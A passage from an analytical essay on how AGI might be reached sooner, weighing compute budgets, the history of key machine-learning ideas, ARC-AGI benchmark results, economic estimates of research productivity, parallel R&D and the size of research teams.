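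OpenAI has since become much bigger. NVIDIA's chief executive has put the cost of one gigawatt of computing capacity at $50–60 billion. At that price, €25 billion would buy about half a gigawatt, while OpenAI is building towards 10. EFAI, which is smaller still, will have about €200 million a year if its first €1 billion has to last five years. That is roughly 4% of what OpenAI was spending on experiments in 2025.

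Some advocates conclude that Europe should spend more, and soon. Pataki and Reddel argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will become more expensive the longer the EU waits. A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to commit €100 billion of public money to data centres and triple its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). But their plan also relies on €1.5 trillion from private investors, 15 times as much.

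Petropoulos and colleagues also doubt that the richest competitor will always win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models with comparatively few resources, and argue that newer training methods have given latecomers a chance to compete. Neither this argument nor Sutskever's about cheap ideas implies that the final system will be cheap to build, so a public laboratory with EFAI's budget is unlikely to build AGI first. It could still help AGI arrive sooner by publishing a good idea for the frontier laboratories to use.

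## How many new ideas are still missing

A published idea can speed up the frontier laboratories only if they still need new ideas, and nobody knows how many they need. Hassabis expects one or two more breakthroughs, LeCun expects a few, and Carmack thinks a handful of simple insights would be enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, started with thirty and merged those that seemed to overlap, so the total depends on how finely he divided them. He argues that progress on one kind of requirement cannot meet the others, so no single new design will produce AGI. His argument is less persuasive for requirements that concern institutions and incentives, because a machine that did office work could rely on the institutions people already have.

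### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The size of the missing ideas may matter as much as their number. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson thinks intelligence accumulates from many small contributions, which teams make and borrow from one another. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights could matter much more, so one project might pull far ahead. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when most of it arrives in a few big steps.

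Hanson gives his reasons in a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. Economists who study innovation have found that most of its value comes from many small improvements, with rare exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, as evidence for his side. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself, without accumulated human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

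Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. If AI research is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to match it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his stronger claim that academic progress, measured this way, is not lumpy in any field.

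Citations are distributed very unevenly, however. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. With the spread that physicists fitted in 2008, the top tenth of papers receive about 44% of all citations. A field can therefore look quite typical on Hanson's test and still owe much of its progress to a few papers.

Citations also miss whatever companies keep secret, as a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out. Another reader compared AI to the first atomic bomb, which relied on many improvements that each added nothing to the yield until scientists combined them and got an explosion equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. Small contributions to AI could likewise produce a sudden result for whoever combines them first. However, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* estimates that large technological jumps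 are rare, and examines arguments that AGI will be an exception. One is that humans have achieved vastly more than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them. The comparison is weak, because evolution did not select for the ability to do science or build cities.

If Hanson is right, AGI needs many teams, because no group could make more than a small share of the contributions. On Yudkowsky's view, one group could in principle be enough, and funding others would mainly raise the chance that somebody finds the insight early.

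Needing a few deep insights rather than many small advances makes the date of AGI harder to predict, but doesn't by itself make it near or far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams would need ten years on average in either case. If AGI needs 10,000 small advances, which the teams make at random at a rate of 1,000 a year, good and bad luck will even out and the teams will almost certainly finish within four months of the ten-year mark. If it needs two deep insights, found one after the other and each taking five years on average, the teams have a 12% chance of finding both within three years and a 9% chance of still searching after twenty. A lucky team could also get further ahead of the others in this second case. Doubling the number of equally good, independent teams would halve the average wait in both cases.

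Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, according to Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts. He had earlier asked researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5–10%, which implies two to four centuries if progress continues at the same pace. Researchers who gave those answers in the early 2010s had not yet seen most of what deep learning would achieve.

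### Five ideas and their delays

The table shows the history of five important ideas behind today's systems, which gives some sense of how long the next might take. Backpropagation finds how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Learning from human feedback trains a model to produce the answers people prefer when they compare several. The dates for "wide use" are approximate and mark when most groups working on the problem named had adopted the idea.

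| Idea | Early statement | Version that others took up | Wide use | Years from early statement | Years from later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970: one student, University of Helsinki | 1986: three people, University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon | Training neural networks, about 1988 | 18 | 2 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980: one researcher, the Japanese broadcaster NHK | 1989: seven people, Bell Labs | Recognising images, about 2013 | 33 | 24 |
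| Transformer | 2017: eight people, Google | The same paper | Processing language, about 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2008: two people, University of Texas at Austin | 2017: six people, mainly OpenAI and DeepMind | Training chatbots, about 2023 | 15 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2022: four people, Stanford and Google | 2024: OpenAI, which credited more than a hundred people | Training frontier models, about 2025 | 3 | 1 |

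All the early statements came from groups of eight people or fewer, which fits Sutskever's point that new ideas have needed few GPUs. The organisations also differed widely, and in four of the five cases someone else produced the version that spread. The delays vary too much to support a standard figure such as LeCun's thirty years.

The delays seem to be getting shorter partly because recent ideas can appear in the table only if they spread quickly. An important idea stated in 2022 that takes until 2045 to spread can't be included yet. The table also leaves out good ideas that researchers never took up, and its starting dates are debatable. For example, the transformer's delay would be a few years longer if the count began with attention.

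Nobody can tell from five successes how many more ideas AGI needs, or how long it will take to think of them. But some of the missing ideas may already be in print, since the convolutional network was published three decades before it became standard.

### Where past gains came from

Dates don't show how much each idea contributed. An earlier analysis had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computation needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each change contributed to that reduction.

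They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). Earlier estimates mostly treated the gain as a fixed multiple, but f can grow with C, in which case the new method gives a larger gain to developers with more compute.

In their first experiments, the researchers put older versions of components back into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer versions each cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Improvements evidently overlap, so combining the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates progress.

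They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, in a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times at a better one. Extending the fitted curves to the largest training runs of 2023 gives these estimates:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
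|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The shift in balance between model size and training text dates from 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Two changes that pay off mainly at large scale together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. That gain is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Even if many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two changes would still account for just over 70% of the earlier estimate.

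The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. The two changes still accounted for most of the efficiency gain when the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves by 25% either way, but LSTMs might do better at large scale if tuned as carefully as transformers. The study also stops at 2023 and measures only the efficiency of pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning models and human feedback.

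These results are lumpier than Hanson's general rule suggests, but they also don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling ahead, because Google published the transformer and much of its benefit appeared only as everyone's training runs grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a series of ever larger modern transformers would seem to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs even if nobody invented anything, but would show no improvement in method relative to an earlier transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is therefore assuming that compute will keep growing.

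This is a problem for small companies, because an idea of this kind may look unimpressive in a cheap experiment. Some ideas might even do worse than the old method on a small model but better on a large one, and a company without much compute would probably discard them.

### Tests of abilities that seemed to need a new idea

A claim that an ability needs a new idea is hard to check unless somebody names the ability and a way to measure it. François Chollet has done both with his ARC-AGI puzzles. In the original test, from 2019, a system must use a few examples to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Chollet noted in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%.

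Chollet was right that larger base models would not be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from his ARC Prize Foundation, reports that they still did badly in March 2026 and attributes the breakthrough to reasoning at the time of answering. So a new idea was needed, but it came within about five years of the test, and the other leading laboratories adopted it within another year.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and 1–2% for o3. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, which a laboratory can generate by the million. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the puzzles' number code for colours, which nobody had given it. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore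 weak evidence that models have learned to combine ideas in general.

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be harder to practise for. A model plays an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people take, which penalises blind trial and error. People have solved every game, though OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

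When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which treats all companies' models alike. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the prompt was revised to invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% after that revision, so the prompt does not explain Astra's jump.

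ARC Prize had also wrongly predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using OpenAI's own memory features, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Perhaps no new idea was needed. Astra arrived within six months of the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, not to any single invention. But OpenAI does not publish its methods in full, so it may have found an important idea and kept it secret. In that case the sceptics were right that something was missing, but it was found within months.

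Alternatively, the test may not have measured the ability well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the early scores were too low. The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them. With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9%.

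The late scores may overstate general learning ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a company could make thousands of games in the same style to train on. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that simple strategies such as repeating one action could make some progress in all 25 public games. But the foundation had accepted that random play would sometimes solve the easy opening levels, which may explain part of this finding, and Astra's 62.7% comes from a separate set of games that is not public.

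Both explanations are probably partly right. Poor memory held the earlier models back, but Astra also did eight times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol under the same handicap. The foundation calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI did not stay ahead for long. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, less than six weeks after GPT-6, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are not strictly comparable, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. Still, the pattern resembles neither one project pulling far ahead of all the others nor a slow, even advance by everyone.

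### Learning from few examples, and continual learning

ARC-AGI-3 bears on several of the abilities that researchers have called missing, but hardly at all on others.

| Ability | Who has called it missing | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a task from few examples | Hassabis, Sutskever, Chollet | Better than most people in small games, after enormous training |
| Continual learning and long-term memory | Hassabis, the AAAI panel | Notes and summaries partly replace them |
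| Long-term planning | Hassabis, LeCun, the AAAI panel | Half of software tasks that take people 16 hours or more |
| Causal reasoning | The AAAI panel | Models discover the hidden rules of simple games |
| Predicting the physical world | LeCun | AMI Labs is working on it and has no product |
| Judging which research is worth doing | Critics of the benchmarks | METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful |

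"Learning from few examples" can refer to how a trained model learns a new task or to how much data its training required. A trained model can now learn a new game from less experience than most people need. Astra did so by writing down the objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented as it went along. But its training used far more text and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime, and Sutskever's complaint is about the amount of training.

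*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an attempt to avoid enormous training runs. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the original ARC-AGI and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary methods can evidently learn a fair amount from little data, but they still do far worse than people, who find most of these puzzles easy.

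In March 2026 the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 paper gave another reason to doubt that models learn as people do. It argued that reasoning models could automate only fields that their training had covered well and where answers could be checked exactly. Astra's results weaken the claim about training coverage, since the games were new to it. They don't test the claim about checking, because a player always finds out when it has completed a level.

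Continual learning has advanced less directly. Developers normally stop changing a model's network once they release it, and further training on new material can damage what it has already learned. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead keep a record of the model's reasoning and summarise it when it gets too long. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% suggest how much a model can gain from good record-keeping.

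Astra could also store what it learned as software. When the foundation let it write and run code, it started one maze game by writing a program to find a path, then added programs for fights and moving guards. A system that kept such tools could get better at a job without changing its network, so AGI may not need a new idea for continual learning. But the foundation designed each game to take a person about 20 minutes at most. Someone who has done a job for a year has also learned what to notice and which problems to ignore, and nobody knows how much of that a model could keep in notes and programs.

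## Whether more people and more teams shorten the work

If AGI still needs new ideas, an obvious way to get them sooner is to pay more people to look for them. Economists have rough estimates of how much this helps in other kinds of research, and the best one for software suggests that ten times the effort makes progress only two or three times as fast. Separate teams can also help if they actually pursue different methods, including ones that a single large group would have dropped.

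### The research production function

A research production function is an equation that relates the rate of progress to the number of researchers and to how much people have already discovered. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so A usually stands for something that knowledge improves, such as the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a computer program.

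The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times as many people.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time knowledge doubles, unless more researchers join.

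Suppose today's researchers would need thirty years to reach AGI. A group ten times as large would have to make the same discoveries, each as hard as before, so β does not affect the comparison. The equation implies that L^λ multiplied by the time taken is the same for both groups, so the time falls by a factor of 10^λ. In the last column of the table, ten of the thirty years are spent on steps that nobody can speed up, such as long training runs that each depend on the one before.

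| λ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Ten times the researchers, with ten fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 21 years | 9.5 years | 16 years |
| 0.3 | 24 years | 15 years | 20 years |

In the middle case without fixed years, ten groups would finish two decades early, in 9.5 years, but their wages would equal 95 years of the present group's wages, about three times the cost of the slower programme. Nobody can hire ten times as many experts overnight. If the number of researchers instead grew by 25% a year, the same work would take about 13 years, and the field would end up 19 times its present size.

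Extra money helps even less than these figures suggest. When research spending is already large, increasing it partly raises the price of scarce staff and equipment, and Erdil and colleagues add that the next person hired may be less productive than the average. Adding the fixed ten years could also count the same delay twice, because a λ measured from past research may already reflect time that people spent waiting for one another's results.

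### Estimates for software

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers test changes on a shared network, so Erdil and colleagues could compare the number of tests completed each day with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07). With that λ, ten times as much testing would make progress about 2.5 times as fast and shorten thirty years of work to about twelve. Changing λ by one standard error either way gives a range of ten to fifteen years.

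But L here is the number of tests, so the estimate is more informative about adding experiments than about hiring people. Developers may also run more tests partly because they have promising changes to try.

Erdil and colleagues had much less data on four other kinds of software. For each, they used a single average rate of progress and the number of authors who had published on the subject. The table also gives the ratio λ/β, which is usually easier to estimate than either exponent. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at that rate multiplied by λ/β.

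| Software | Research effort measured by | λ (90% interval) | λ/β (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.39 (0.26–0.52) | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
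| Linear programming | Authors | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The chess intervals follow from the standard errors. The others depend heavily on Erdil and colleagues' prior assumption of a median of 1 for both exponents. The interval for computer vision is so wide that ten times as many researchers might make progress twice as fast or a million times as fast. Computer vision and reinforcement learning are the two fields closest to AGI research, so the lack of firm estimates for them is a serious gap. Researchers in those fields also used increasing amounts of compute over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute.

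*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ for software research at 0.4 and λ/β at 1.25, which gives a β of 0.32. It allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in β. In the next calculation, which fits the equation to current progress, it uses a λ of 0.14 instead. This may be a mistake, but the difference matters because, with a λ of 0.14, ten times the spending would only cut the thirty years to about 22.

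Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates from economic research more generally, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. A λ between 0.3 and 0.5 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for AI, although nobody has measured it well for people working in the field. λ also matters when laboratories add AI systems as researchers, because these systems can duplicate one another's work, as people can, and need compute for their experiments.

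### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied the other exponent in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate in various industries, products and companies by the number of researchers responsible for it. They call this ratio research productivity, and it fell sharply in nearly every case. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips. By the time of their study, keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At one doubling roughly every two years, each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the last.

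Research productivity also fell in the American economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year while productivity grew by 1.41%. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1. With those values, each time productivity doubles, the country needs nearly nine times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the national data and could not separate the two exponents. Productivity and research effort had risen together so steadily that 67 years of figures contained about as much information on λ and β as three unrelated years would. The data did not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. Erdil and colleagues don't draw that strange conclusion, but they say that anyone who believes researchers drove American growth needs reasons beyond these data.

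The researcher numbers are also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues estimated them by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. They also wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because so many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. The researchers behind AI are hard to count for the same reason, since they include people who worked on chip design, mathematics and video games as well as those who call themselves AI researchers.

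Another objection, from Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that there is no obvious reason why a constant number of researchers should keep producing constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues treat such growth as normal and say that ideas are getting harder to find when maintaining it takes more people.

This objection is especially relevant to AI because nobody agrees on a natural unit of progress. As a rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's capabilities index correspond to one doubling of the task horizon. A steady gain in points would then be steady percentage growth in the task horizon but falling percentage growth in the index. Two forecasters could fit the equation to the same models and research budgets and get very different values of β because they measured progress differently.

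Whatever unit is used, frontier laboratories have kept up their pace while their budgets grew quickly. If β in AI research is similar to Stockfish's, each doubling in efficiency would take a laboratory that stopped growing 39% longer than the one before.

### Different approaches and copies of the same one

In the equation, every researcher adds to a single stock of knowledge. But thousands of people could work efficiently on a method that will never produce AGI, and hiring more people to work on it would not help.

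Suppose ten approaches each have a 10% chance of producing AGI within a decade, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, so a funder who backs all ten has a 65% chance of success. If ten teams all follow the same approach, and its merits alone decide the outcome, the chance is still 10%. An average of one team succeeds in both cases, but teams that share an approach would all succeed together one time in ten, when a single success would have been enough.

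Real approaches fall somewhere in between, because they can share an obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the coming decade's computers are too slow for AGI by any method, and that each approach has a 20% chance of succeeding if they are fast enough. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now 45% instead of 65%. LeCun's world models and Sutskever's work on generalisation use different methods, but both would fail if human-level learning needed far more computing power than either man expects.

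In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, published an analysis of when such parallel efforts are worth their cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts his main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of proving good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing one that isn't good takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes only one of them, choosing a good one if it can. The last column adds $1 million for every month the Air Force has to wait.

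| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | 64% | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | 78% | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | 87% | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

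Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the extra $10 million often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Three are best if a month's delay costs $1 million. Nelson concluded that people should hesitate to call independent, competing efforts wasteful.

Scherer, who had worked on the same problem, added the last row to cover an option Nelson had not considered, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest option in the table but also the slowest, and it is the best choice when a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer's general rule is to try more approaches at once when the result is more valuable. The case for trying them in turn is stronger if people can use what they learn from one attempt in the next. Parallel teams also benefit if they can learn from one another as they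 work.

The atomic bomb was valuable enough to justify pursuing several methods at once. In May 1942, American officials were supporting five ways of making material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge one of the best, but it proved too difficult and officials cancelled its plant within a year, although several countries later found it the best way to enrich uranium. If the government had backed only the favourite of December 1941, it could easily have lost a year or more.

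Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier version of the work, gives three conditions that favour parallel projects: the advance is large, people are very unsure which approach is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the finished system. AGI research clearly meets the first two, and it meets the third for any idea whose value shows in a small model. But an idea like the transformer, whose advantage Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with scale, might need a prototype almost as expensive as the finished system. A funder could afford to try only a few ideas like that, but many that can be tested in small models.

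### How researchers should divide among approaches

Nelson assumed that somebody was in charge and could order several prototypes. But most scientists choose their own projects. Kitcher (1990), a philosopher of science, asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* whether their separate choices would produce a sensible overall plan. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, which everyone considers the better method, or guess and build models. Each chemist sensibly picks the better method, so if it cannot solve the problem, they will all fail.

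In the simplest version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people help most, and no number can raise the chance above p. Let N be the total number of researchers. If only one of two methods can be right, the best number to put on the first is

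n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 researchers, a k of 0.1, and limits of 50% for the better method and 25% for the worse one, the best division under the formula is about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the other. Their combined chance of success is then about 75%, compared with 50% if all 100 chose the better method. The best division is nearly even, although one method is twice as promising, because the fiftieth person on a method adds very little.

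Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to get it. A crowded method is then less attractive, because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning the prize. With the same numbers, the chemists stop switching when 68 are using the better method and 32 the other, and their chance of success is 74%, almost as good as under the best possible plan. A scientific community can therefore do better when its members pursue a prize than when they all choose the method they honestly think most promising.

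This stops working if a method needs many researchers before it achieves much. Nobody then gains by being the first to leave the popular method, and the whole field can stay on it. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, whose director can move a group of people all at once. Investors in AMI Labs or SSI are paying for something similar. One researcher at a frontier laboratory who wanted to try world models might get nowhere alone, but a company with $1 billion can hire enough people to test the idea fairly.

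Kitcher accepts that his model is highly idealised, since its chemists know each method's chances and can recognise a correct answer immediately. AI researchers know neither p nor k for world models or program synthesis, and they can't easily tell a method that has failed from one that needs more compute. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's approach and proposed one in which scientists explore a landscape of research approaches and learn how good each is only by trying it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models of this kind, finds that many of the benefits come from differences among the researchers themselves.

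Stubborn minorities have also been useful in the past. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, yet the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable at the time. Hinton's small group of neural-network researchers played a similar part in AI. Such examples are easy to find because the minority turned out to be right, but Kitcher also defends the few chemists who kept working on phlogiston, a theory of burning that was wrong.

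For AI, the model implies that a field with many researchers should seldom assign all of them to the approach most likely to succeed. Frontier laboratories now employ so many people on language models that, under almost any plausible assumptions, moving some of them to another approach would do little harm to that work. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on whether any other approach has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

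### Small and large teams

The most influential evidence that small teams produce more original work comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They published it in *Nature* in 2019, after analysing more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a "disruption index", which depends on what later authors cite. If later papers cite a work without citing its references, it has presumably replaced what came before. If they cite both, it has probably developed existing ideas. The index is

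D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the work in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 for work that purely develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely displaces them.

A 2017 draft of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans's *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that as teams grew from one to fifty people, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Scientists who choose small teams may differ from those who choose large ones, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and nearly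 two thirds of the effect remained.

The result was weakest in the areas most relevant to AI. Computing and engineering were among the few exceptions to the pattern for papers, probably because the data covered only journals, and researchers in those fields mostly publish at conferences. Among the software projects, 69% received the highest possible score, so the score does little to distinguish between them.

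Petersen and colleagues challenged the finding in 2024. They measured disruption over the five years after publication, allowed for the length of each paper's reference list and its number of citations, and found that larger teams' papers were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that five years was too short, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to attract attention. When they repeated the analysis on older papers and counted at least ten years of citations, small teams' papers were again more disruptive.

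A more basic problem with the index has since complicated that defence. A paper's score can fall simply because it lists more references. Suppose that 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. The paper's score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. Now suppose that the paper had reported the same work but listed more references. Perhaps 20 of the first 60 papers also cite one of the added references, and the number that cite only the references rises to 300. The score falls to zero, although the discovery is the same.

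*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) shows that this matters because larger teams list more references. Using 47 million publications, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption, whether citations were counted over two years or thirty, so counting them for longer does not restore the original result.

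They also designed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To check the index, they measured how often it ranked a prize-winning paper above an ordinary one. For computer-science papers that had won awards for lasting influence, it did so 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the old index and 50% expected by chance.

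This is good evidence that the old index is flawed, but weaker evidence that large teams are better. The new index gives high scores to papers with more citations than the works they cite. Prize-winning papers and larger teams' papers both tend to be cited more often, so the index may partly measure fame. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. Larger teams may simply have more money, better equipment or more important topics.

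In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, advised funders to act like venture capitalists and support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". The calculation about ten independent approaches supports this advice even if his finding about team size is wrong. But public programmes may not benefit from funding smaller teams, because in the 2017 draft, small teams supported by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a team may feel bound to its original plan once it has the money.

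All of these studies count a paper's authors, which is very different from counting a company's employees. A frontier laboratory can contain hundreds of small teams, and a start-up can put its whole staff on one project. Google employed tens of thousands of people when eight of them wrote the transformer paper. A funder therefore could not use even a firm result about team size to decide whether to back a large laboratory or a small company.

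## Whether AI systems can take over the research

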